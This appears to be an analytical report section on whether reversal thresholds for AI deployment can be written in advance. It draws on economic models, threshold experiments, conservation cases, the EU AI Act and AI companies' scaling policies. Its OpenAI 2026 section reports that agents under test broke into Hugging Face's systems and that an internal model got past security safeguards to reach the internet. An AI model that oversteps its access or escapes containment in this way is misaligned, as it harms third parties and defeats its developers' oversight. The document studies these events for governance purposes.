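*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a point past which institutions cannot rebuild their human capacity and tries to estimate when they would reach it. In its model, an institution loses a fraction of its capacity each year. It loses more when it delegates more decisions to AI, and it has an additional loss if its remaining capacity goes unused.

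Under the baseline assumption that full delegation erodes 8% of capacity a year and disuse another 9%, institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years. They take 40 to 50 years if the rates are 3% and 2%, and 8 to 12 years if both are 15%. If the rates do vary this much between institutions, a fixed time limit, such as a maximum of ten years of heavy delegation, would come decades too early for some and possibly too late for others.

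The model is weak evidence for the threshold, though. The paper treats it as reassuring that a threshold exists under all three sets of rates. But in the printed equation, capacity can only fall or stay the same, so an institution that keeps delegating will eventually drop below any threshold we choose. The equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so it can't be used to work out when rebuilding becomes impossible.

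The paper's historical test also has a problem. It puts American federal spending on prevention at $150 billion in 2007 and calls this about 86% of all federal spending. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the share was nearer 5%.

More usefully, the paper suggests tracking how long policy experts stay in jobs concerned with prevention, and how often people challenge the AI's recommendations. A government could track both without knowing the rate of decay. The number of challenges is harder to interpret than tenure, because people will also challenge an AI less often if it gets better.

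### Option value

Economists reached a similar conclusion about irreversible decisions in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about building on natural land, and Claude Henry, working separately, showed that an irreversible choice must meet a higher standard than a reversible one if people expect to learn something by waiting.

Suppose the mammography hospital is deciding whether to let its spare radiologists go for good. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores interest.) Letting them go saves €1 million this year. Next year it saves another €1 million if the AI still works well, which has a probability of 70%, and it costs the hospital €4 million if the AI doesn't. The expected gain in millions is

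1 + 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.5

so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours letting them go. But suppose the hospital can keep them for one more year and find out in the meantime whether the AI holds up. It gives up this year's saving, and next year it lets the radiologists go only if the news is good. The expected gain is then 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 million, which is better than 0.5. The hospital should wait, even if it has no particular dislike of risk.

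The hospital across the city can borrow readers, so a failure might cost it only €2 million. Letting its radiologists go now is worth €1.1 million to that hospital, and it shouldn't wait. With these numbers, a hospital should wait if a failure would cost it more than about €3.3 million. The two hospitals correctly reach opposite answers by the same reasoning.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the hospital learns something from it. If the AI's weaknesses will take ten years to show, keeping the radiologists for one more year mostly costs money.

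### The Dixit and Pindyck rule

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give the standard formula for how much higher the bar should be in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They consider a firm that can make an irreversible investment whenever it likes, at a fixed cost, while the value of the benefit moves up and down at random. The firm should invest once

benefit / cost = *b* / (*b* − 1)

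where

*b* = 1/2 − (*r* − *d*)/*σ*² + √[((*r* − *d*)/*σ*² − 1/2)² + 2*r*/*σ*²]

Here *r* is the interest rate. The payout rate *d* is the yearly yield, as a share of the investment's value, that the firm forgoes while it waits. The volatility *σ* measures how widely the value swings in a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test requires only a ratio above 1.

The rule comes from comparing investing with waiting. While the firm waits, its right to invest is worth *A* × *V*^*b*, where *V* is the current value of the benefit and *A* is a constant. At the best moment to invest, this must equal the profit from investing, *V* − *I*, where *I* is the cost. The two must also change at the same rate with respect to *V*, or the firm would do better by investing slightly earlier or later. Together, these conditions give *V* = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1).

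When the interest and payout rates are both 4%, the formula for *b* simplifies to 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/*σ*²). At a volatility of 20%, *b* is 2 and the benefit has to be twice the cost. At 40%, *b* is about 1.37 and the benefit has to be about 3.7 times the cost.

| Volatility | Payout rate | *b* | Required ratio of benefit to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
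| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.4 |

(The interest rate is 4% in every row.)

The last row shows why the benefits lost by waiting matter. A system that finds extra cancers from the first day has a high payout rate, and a hospital that delays deployment loses those benefits for as long as it waits. The required ratio can also change over time. If a few years of experience reduce volatility from 40% to 20%, the required ratio falls from 3.7 to 2, so a ratio that was right at launch becomes too strict.

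These numbers deserve little weight for AI. An oil company can estimate volatility from decades of oil prices, but the benefits of an AI system in one hospital have no market price, so the hospital would have to guess. Doubling the guess from 20% to 40% nearly doubles the required ratio. The rule also assumes that the investment is completely irreversible and that the firm can wait forever. If a hospital could recover some of what it gave up, the required ratio should be lower. Finally, the rule is for deciding when to take an irreversible step, but the hospital loses its readers gradually, so it would have to apply the rule to each decision not to replace a reader who leaves.

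### Differences between sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster eventually reveals this, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. One of their examples is generative AI in secondary schools, which might be unable to give it up even after it became clear that it harmed learning.

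The best plan for society is for a sector to switch once

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains in a year, where *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the qualities of the old and new technologies and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the loss it risks. People assign probability *μ* to the technology being harmful. If it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of *λ* per year, and the sector then has probability *η* of getting stuck. The bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector, which includes the output it would have had from the old technology and the harm *δ* beyond what the new one still produces. Both grow, at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ, and *ρ* is the discount rate.

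Suppose the old technology produces 1 unit a year, the new one produces 1.2 and would do 1.5 units of harm a year if it turned out badly. With growth rates of 1% and 2% and a discount rate of 5%, the bracket comes to 35 units. If *μ* is 20% and *λ* is 10%, the chance of a disaster in a given year is about 2%. A sector with a 10% chance of getting stuck then risks 0.07 units a year to gain 0.2, and should switch. A sector with a 50% chance risks 0.35 units, and should wait. (These numbers are invented too.)

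If no disaster occurs, the waiting sector should switch within about eight years. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is harmful, and by then that probability has halved to 10%. The sector would then risk about 0.18 units a year by switching, less than it would gain.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulating all sectors alike helps but generally falls short of the best outcome, which sector-specific taxes can achieve. If a government cannot tailor taxes, they suggest that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may be a good option. Without regulation, firms tend to adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm, and they can even adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy.

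Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that the faster a new technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it, because a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong. This surprising result holds in the published version, provided that the harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for thresholds. The first is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. In reality, a hospital that waits learns mostly from hospitals that didn't, so if everyone waits, they may all learn very little. The second is that each sector's chance of getting stuck is independent of the others'. But the city hospital's chance depends on its neighbours, because it is counting on borrowing their readers and they may be letting those readers go. If every hospital sets its trigger assuming it can borrow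 readers from the rest, every trigger will be too low, even though each looks reasonable on its own.

The model supports different thresholds for different sectors, but it doesn't show that they can't be set in advance. As long as no disaster happens, the estimated danger falls along a path that anyone can calculate on the first day. A regulator who knew the model's parameters could publish the date on which each sector may switch, many years ahead. Real regulators don't know the parameters, which is a serious problem but a separate one from variation between sectors.

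### What experts think

The best evidence on expert opinion comes from a survey that Schuett and colleagues published in August 2025. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 people took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

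| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| There should be different risk thresholds for different types of harm | 1.22 |
| Some thresholds should depend on other factors, such as users, deployment context or release strategy | 0.94 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule, because risk estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |

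The experts clearly rejected a single number for everything, but setting a different limit for each type of harm, such as deaths and economic damage, isn't the same as setting one for each hospital or country. The statement about deployment context comes closest to supporting local limits, but by context Schuett and colleagues mostly mean whether a company offers a model through its own servers or publishes it. The support for harmonisation counts against local limits, although that statement was only that countries should set thresholds in similar ways as far as possible. Countries could do that by sharing a method and still end up with different values.

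The statement in the last row was an argument against a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system above the threshold, so the zero means that participants as a group neither accepted nor rejected that argument. They were more positive about other thresholds that could force a reversal, with a mean of 1.07 for using red lines to decide whether to roll back or shut down a deployed system and 0.71 for using capability thresholds for the same purpose.

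Only 116 people finished the survey, and Schuett and colleagues describe the results as suggestive. They didn't ask directly whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied thresholds are. None of the statements mentions irreversibility. The answers are two years old, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then.

### "Irreversible" in the EU's AI Act

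The EU's AI Act, which covers 27 countries, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include AI failures that cause "serious and irreversible disruption" to the running of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The Act doesn't specify how long a disruption must last, or how much it must cost to repair, before it counts as irreversible.

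The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a list of things to consider instead of a number. They include whether:

- someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- the incident has contaminated water, soil or air;
- essential records are gone, such as patient data or financial transactions, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them;
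- a critical site such as a power substation is out of action, and repairing or replacing it would take years;
- a satellite is lost and replacing it would take a lengthy procedure.

Several of these depend on the setting. If a faulty AI system destroys a large transformer, the disruption may be irreversible for a grid operator that has to order a new one but reversible for an operator with a spare. The Commission did give a number for serious harm to property, saying in its guidance that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, though it treats other factors as more important.

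Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption within two days, compared with fifteen days for most other serious incidents. Under the guidance, a provider that cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway. A reversal trigger could work similarly, requiring people to act when they have good reason to think they are near the point of no return, even if they cannot yet prove it.

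As it stands, the definition cannot serve as a reversal trigger, because it applies only after the damage has happened. The reporting deadlines don't track irreversibility very closely either. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models allows two days for an irreversible disruption of infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The theft of model weights falls under the longer deadline, even though stolen weights are harder to recover than almost any power station is to restore.

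This may take a while to matter in practice. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the EU has moved the deadlines for its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is less clear whether the duty to report incidents moves with them.

### A written value for each setting

An obvious reply to the case for context is that it rules out only a universal value. The three hospitals at the start of this section need different triggers, but each can work out its own number and write it down before deploying the AI. To do that, a hospital must know how many readers it needs, how fast it loses them, how long it takes to replace them and how many it could borrow. It already knows most of this, or could find out in a week.

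Changing conditions are a harder problem, but a hospital can often write the condition into the trigger. The city hospital could commit to acting at eight readers while its neighbours have a signed agreement to lend three, and at eleven if the agreement lapses. It could also ask the neighbours each year how many practised readers they still have, to find out whether the hospitals are all counting on each other.

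This reply works less well where nobody knows the inputs. No one can calculate how much AI-generated disinformation a democracy can take, and even Anthropic, which can test its own models freely, has found it hard to tell whether they have passed its thresholds. This uncertainty is a better reason to set the number cautiously than to have no number. Climate scientists faced a similar problem and chose the careful end of the range.

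It is also dangerous to say that boundaries move, even when they do, because anyone who wants to continue a deployment can claim that the boundary has moved outwards. When the mammography hospital gets down to eleven readers, a manager who needs the savings might say that recruitment is faster than it used to be, or that the latest version of the AI is more reliable. Either claim might be true, but people are most likely to make such claims when they would lose something by stopping. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed more strongly with the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds (1.54) than with almost any other.

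Someone could easily use moving boundaries as an excuse, though Thomä and Caldecott don't. They say that society cannot afford to "wait and see", and their project is now trying to define usable thresholds. A hospital can guard against such excuses by requiring anyone who says the boundary has moved outwards to prove it. If the manager says that the neighbours would help, the manager should get them to sign an agreement before the hospital lowers its trigger from eleven to eight.

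## The case that unwritten thresholds are discovered only in a crisis

Suppose the mammography hospital decides that its situation changes too much for a written trigger, and trusts its managers to know when to stop. Nobody calls a meeting while the AI is working well, so the hospital learns how many readers it needed only when the AI fails and five readers are left.

People who favour written thresholds expect that unwritten ones will often be discovered only in a crisis, for three reasons. Stopping a deployment gets harder the longer it runs. A vague limit becomes clear only after someone has crossed it. And people who share a risk find it hard to act together if they don't know where the danger begins.

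### Why stopping looks worse later

Before the launch, the hospital loses nothing by agreeing to stop at some point, but three years later, stopping means finding new staff and explaining the expense. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a less obvious problem, *time inconsistency*, which arises even if the person in charge is well informed and wants the best for everyone.

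One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it will want to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have avoided the whole expense.

Every decision the government made was the best one available at the time. It went wrong because it never took into account how its later decision would affect what people did earlier. In the two-period version of the argument, *S* is social welfare, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are what people do in each period, and *π*₂ is the government's policy in the second. A government that decides when the time comes chooses *π*₂ so that

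∂*S*/∂*x*₂ × ∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂ + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ = 0

The best plan made in advance has another term on the left side:

∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂ × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ × ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁]

This term is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier behaviour, multiplied by what that behaviour is worth to society. On the flood plain, it covers the houses people build because they expect dams. By the time the government decides whether to build the dams, those houses are already there, so it leaves the term out of its calculation.

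A regulator of AI could end up in the same position. Suppose it promises to suspend the screening AI at any hospital where a serious fault appears, and that each hospital has a 20% chance of such a fault (all the numbers here are invented). A hospital can keep its spare readers for €1 million. A suspension then costs it another €1 million, while a hospital without spare readers has to stop screening, which costs €10 million. Leaving a faulty AI running does €8 million of harm, all of it to patients.

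A hospital that believes the promise expects to pay €1.2 million if it keeps its readers and €2 million if it doesn't, so it keeps them. But it shouldn't believe the promise, because if a fault appears at a hospital with no spare readers, the regulator will accept an €8 million loss from leaving the AI running over a €10 million loss from suspending it. A hospital that expects this lets its readers go and pays nothing, while its patients face an expected loss of €1.6 million. That is more than the €1.2 million it would have cost to keep the readers and suspend the AI when necessary.

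A trigger solves this problem only if hospitals know about it and the regulator can't easily abandon it. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and suggest making the rules slow to change except in emergencies. The emergency exception is risky here, because a hospital with no readers will describe the suspension as an emergency. It might be better to let people tighten a trigger at once but make them wait before loosening it.

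The argument is theoretical, and people can revise their expectations. Users who had seen OpenAI bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 had some reason to think protest would work again. OpenAI withdrew the model anyway, and users of its other models may now be less sure of keeping them.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the difference as one of timing, in that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. "Withdraw the AI before dependence on it becomes excessive" is a standard, and a hospital following it may not find out what "excessive" means until there is an inquiry.

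Standards are often the sensible choice, because a good rule takes research that is wasted if the situation hardly ever comes up. Suppose a rule costs €300,000 to work out, and deciding whether someone has complied costs €5,000 per case under the rule and €20,000 under a standard. The rule then pays for itself only after 20 cases. A standard also gets clearer as courts decide cases, so hospitals in later cases would know better what it requires.

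However, this process needs a first case, which may be a loss that nobody can undo. If relying on a vague standard adds one percentage point to the chance of an irreversible €50 million loss, it adds €500,000 in expected costs, and the rule is worth writing even for a single deployment. If the hospital could recover from the loss for €1 million, the standard would add only €10,000 and would still be the better choice unless many hospitals were in the same situation.

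Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that when a limit is set is separate from how precise it is. A rule can be long and complicated, like a trigger that changes with the neighbours' agreement to lend readers, as long as people can work out what it requires before they act.

A regulator can also make a standard clearer before any harm occurs. The European Commission's draft list of factors does this to some extent for "serious and irreversible disruption". A hospital could also ask for a ruling before it lets its readers go, as companies sometimes ask a tax office about a deal before they sign it. That works for decisions with an obvious date, but a hospital whose readers retire one by one may never see a need to ask.

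### The threshold experiments

Some points of no return depend on what many people do together. Hospitals that count on borrowing one another's readers face one, and AI companies might face another if each would slow down only when the rest did. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether groups can avoid such a point in an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

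The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11, enough to buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Each player also had a separate €20, so that nobody would lose money overall. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but they were not binding.

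When players know that the threshold is 150 chips, they have a good reason to cooperate. If the other nine buy 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 on 15 chips and save everyone, including himself, from losing €15 each.

In another version, a computerised wheel chose the threshold, anywhere from 100 to 200, after the players had bought their chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and pays the buyer another €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs the buyer €1 and returns €0.20. The same chip returns €2 to the group as a whole, so all ten players would do better if they all bought the maximum of 20 chips, but each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others.

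The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, and the other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than pledged. Ten of these 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. All 20 groups that didn't know the threshold suffered the loss. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four faced at least an 80% risk and lost when the wheel stopped.

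In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. If everyone else is buying enough chips to be completely safe, a player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost payment. The extra risk costs that player €15 divided by the width of the range. Cooperation should therefore hold when the range is no wider than

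15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

Five sets of ten groups played the game, with these results:

| Threshold in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row all had at least a 30% chance of escaping, so cooperation did break down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly. The second study probably reuses that data, in which case it doesn't count as a replication of those two results.

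A written threshold would not necessarily have saved the losing groups, because they didn't know where the danger began and writing down a number couldn't have told them. In 2012, the groups that were uncertain only about the threshold even proposed their own targets, averaging 166 chips, but then bought 77.

Barrett and Dannenberg think countries in this position need penalties that don't depend on nature. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't join. A written trigger could work similarly if crossing it carried a definite penalty, such as losing the right to add new users until the indicator recovers.

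The students played for a few euros, as equals, and made their final choice only once. Companies and governments deal with one another for years and can retaliate against anyone who falls behind, which should make cooperation easier. But they also have far more to gain by carrying on, and nobody tells them that the threshold lies between 100 and 200. The experiments are therefore better evidence about incentives than about how often AI companies would cooperate. They also have little bearing on a hospital that depends only on its own readers, since it has nobody to coordinate with.

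### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat of about 3.5 grams that lived only on one Australian island in the Indian Ocean. It was common until 1984, but surveys in 1994 and 1998 found it in marked decline, and nobody established why. The government's *National Recovery Plan for the Christmas Island Pipistrelle Pipistrellus murrayi* (Schulz and Lumsden, 2004) aimed to find the cause, keep the bat viable in the wild and clarify whether it was a separate species. The plan was to cost A$276,000, plus the cost of dealing with the threats once someone had identified them.

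*Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) describes how monitoring detected the bats' decline. By 2006, biologists had shown that the population had fallen by more than 80% since 1994. The government changed the bat's status from endangered to critically endangered, and scientists monitoring the bats urged the environment minister to have the survivors caught as an insurance population.

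In January 2009, perhaps 20 pipistrelles were left. Specialists advised that captive breeding was feasible and that the species would be extinct by June without an immediate rescue. The minister recommended a trial on a similar bat first and set up an expert group, which on 28 June recommended catching the pipistrelles as soon as practicable. The government agreed three days later. In August the rescuers found only one bat and couldn't catch it. A detector picked up the last call on 26 August.

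Martin and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs triggers that turn it into action, but the pipistrelle's monitoring already had one. *Counting the books while the library burns* (Lindenmayer et al., 2013) examined 122 Australian recovery plans for threatened animals and found that only five, including the pipistrelle's, had monitoring with defined trigger points. The pipistrelle's trigger was a confirmed large fall in numbers. When biologists confirmed the fall, the government took the required action and changed the bat's legal status. The indicator and the value were good enough, but the required action did nothing for the bats.

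The orange-bellied parrot, another threatened Australian species, fared better. In March 2010 its recovery team, which included government agencies, researchers and conservation groups, concluded that the wild population would die out within three to five years. The team decided to strengthen the captive population and started work within a day. Over the next breeding season, it brought 21 more young birds into captivity.

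According to Martin and colleagues, the team acted because of this forecast, not because the number of parrots had fallen to a written threshold. But its plan already included actions to take in response to monitoring, it had bred parrots in captivity since 1986, and ministers recognised its authority. In the pipistrelle's case, the people counting the bats had no power to act, and decision-makers kept asking for more advice.

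Comparing two species can't show which of these differences mattered. Some of the paper's authors had helped to manage one or the other, so they aren't neutral observers. The authors accept that the bat may have been beyond saving, and note that the animals people rescue tend to be more appealing than a tiny bat.

Australian officials have since taken up the idea of triggers. The NSW Government's *Setting trigger points for evidence-based threatened species management* defines a trigger point as a threshold that sets off a predefined intervention if a species crosses it. People may still attach triggers to the wrong things. *How practitioners integrate decision triggers with existing metrics in conservation monitoring* (2019) reviewed eight monitoring programmes and found triggers on 54% of the indirect measures but only 10% of the direct ones, such as counts of native species. A hospital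 could easily make the same mistake by setting a trigger for the AI's error rate but none for the number of people who can work without it.

### OpenAI from July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in began on 11 July, and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Nine days therefore passed before anyone could begin deciding what to stop.

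OpenAI then slowed down in steps. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached OpenAI's most serious level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it said it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September.

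Later that month, an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard.

OpenAI had written limits long before this. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. By late May 2026, OpenAI also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks including hacking and loss of control.

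These limits were a poor fit for the July break-in. The restriction on deploying High models didn't settle what should happen after an accident in a test. The Critical level does apply during development, but OpenAI didn't class any model as Critical until Astra on 1 September. Both limits depended on a model's capabilities, while the emergency concerned something agents had already done.

OpenAI seems to have had no preset trigger specifying how serious a break-in had to be, which work would then stop, and what would have to be true before it restarted. It decided the scope of the pauses after the event, and the September pause was much broader than the one in August. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has met it.

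People had trouble telling what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to the model that got onto the internet, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. If OpenAI had published a trigger for pausing, people could have checked the event against it.

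The episode doesn't fit the theory of time inconsistency very well, though. OpenAI stopped work twice, to its own disadvantage, apparently without a written rule that forced it to. It later shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. But pausing training mostly delays future products, and withdrawing a model that customers already depend on would be harder. The July break-in was serious, but it left OpenAI able to stop and think, a chance that a company doesn't get once it has published a model's weights.

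In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to revise its limits. On 30 November, its leaders proposed capping how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards due before each further step. Business Standard's report notes that there is no agreed way to measure that distance, so the cap is still far from a usable trigger.

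On the same day, its rival Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may have set a limit without a crisis of its own, although the whole industry had already seen OpenAI's crisis.

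### Cases chosen in hindsight

A critic could say that all this evidence comes from looking at disasters and noticing that a rule was missing. After any disaster, someone can think of a rule that would have prevented it. Lindenmayer and his co-authors searched for populations that died out while being monitored, and found 34. They didn't search for populations that recovered without a trigger, and there must be many.

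Their survey of recovery plans can't settle the matter either. Most of the species in the 117 plans without trigger points are still alive, and one of the five plans with them was for the pipistrelle. This doesn't show that triggers are harmful, since people may be more likely to write them for species in serious trouble, but the pipistrelle isn't proof that triggers work.

Lindenmayer and his co-authors give a more encouraging example, the Channel Island fox in California, which was managed under a carefully structured plan with triggers. The fox has since recovered, and in 2016 the American government took three of its subspecies off the endangered list. But other measures could explain the recovery, because conservationists had spent years breeding foxes in captivity and removing the eagles that ate them.

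Martin and colleagues say that only a systematic comparison of many cases could separate the effects of leadership, governance and an animal's charm. Isolating the effect of triggers would take the same kind of comparison, and there are too few AI cases to make one. The arguments from time inconsistency and from the harm a first mistake could do are stronger, because they don't depend on picking the right examples.

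### What a crisis teaches

People also learn things from a crisis that they couldn't have known before it. Two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, and investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue, which the designers had badly underestimated. Manufacturers built and tested later airliners differently as a result. A committee writing safety thresholds for jet airliners in 1950 might well have chosen the wrong ones.

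Aviation could learn this way because the industry could still change its designs after losing two aircraft. Hospitals could do the same if they adopted AI at different times, since the first to get into trouble would warn the rest. If they all bought the same system in the same year and laid off their readers at the same rate, the rest would already be in trouble when the warning came.

People can sometimes set a threshold without knowing the cause of the problem, too. Biologists never found out what was killing the pipistrelles, but they could tell when to start catching bats from how fast the numbers were falling. The cause was unknown in 14 of the 34 cases that Lindenmayer and his co-authors collected. Similarly, without foreseeing how its agents might break in, an AI company could decide in advance that any break-in will stop all tests of that kind until someone has found out how it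 happened.

A trigger this general will sometimes stop work over something trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have. If that happens every week, staff will look for ways around the rule. So somebody still has to decide how serious an incident must be to stop work, and may get it wrong until a few incidents have happened.

A crisis doesn't always lead to a rule, either. Lindenmayer's example is the greater glider, a marsupial that was common in Booderee National Park in 2003 and had disappeared from it by 2007, while researchers were counting it. The park's monitoring programme had no trigger points, although another glider species had died out there in the 1980s. By 2013, managers still hadn't decided what to change, and a plan to reintroduce the glider for about US$160,000 had lost out to other priorities. Meanwhile, the number of monitoring sites with common ringtail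 possums had fallen from 71 to fewer than five.

### Written thresholds that are wrong or ignored

Written numbers can fail, as they did in Kydland and Prescott's own field. In 1977 they thought steady growth in the money supply was safer than trying to manage the economy from year to year. Several central banks adopted targets for money growth around that time, but the relationship between money and prices proved unstable, and most of them dropped the targets. Many later still bound themselves in advance, but to a target for inflation, and left their officials to work out how to reach it.

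People may also treat a written limit as a target. In the 2012 experiment, the groups that knew exactly what they faced bought 150.9 chips on average when they needed 150. They left almost no margin, so one unreliable player could make a whole group fail. If the mammography hospital's trigger is eleven readers, its managers will probably feel comfortable at twelve, so the hospital has to allow for its own errors when choosing the number.

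In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) recommend adequate safety margins to allow for this kind of uncertainty. They describe thresholds as one of the few mechanisms AI companies may be willing to use to refuse a release. They also want governments, academics and civil society to help set the limits, because a company that profits from a release shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is safe enough.

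A company can also write a sound limit and then abandon it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A written limit doesn't prevent this, but it gives outsiders something to hold the company to, and journalists reported Anthropic's change within days. If the mammography hospital never writes down a minimum number of readers, its managers can let the number fall from eleven to five without breaking a promise.

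## What written thresholds have done inside AI companies

Anthropic's promise to pause was an if-then commitment, the form most AI companies use for their written limits. Say a company worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Before training starts, it writes down how much help would be too much, how it will test for that, and what protection the model would then need, such as filters on its answers and tighter security for its weights. If the model is that capable and the protection isn't ready, the company waits. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree to this, because those who think it never will expect the promise to be a very small burden.

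Companies published these commitments as rough drafts. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He thought properly researched standards could easily take decades. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the questions they left open.

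### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy used "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need.

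Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the changes. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because its best tests changed too often for prior board approval to be practical. Staff instead had to argue that a model was still far enough from the danger level. Anthropic also dropped a sixfold buffer between its current models and that level, because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise number. It moved the deadline for full assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six, after finding that the shorter schedule left people running tests when they should have been improving them.

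These are good reasons, but the buffer was meant to provide lead time. A number that nobody can justify precisely may still be better than no number, as with the cautious limit climate scientists set on carbon dioxide.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

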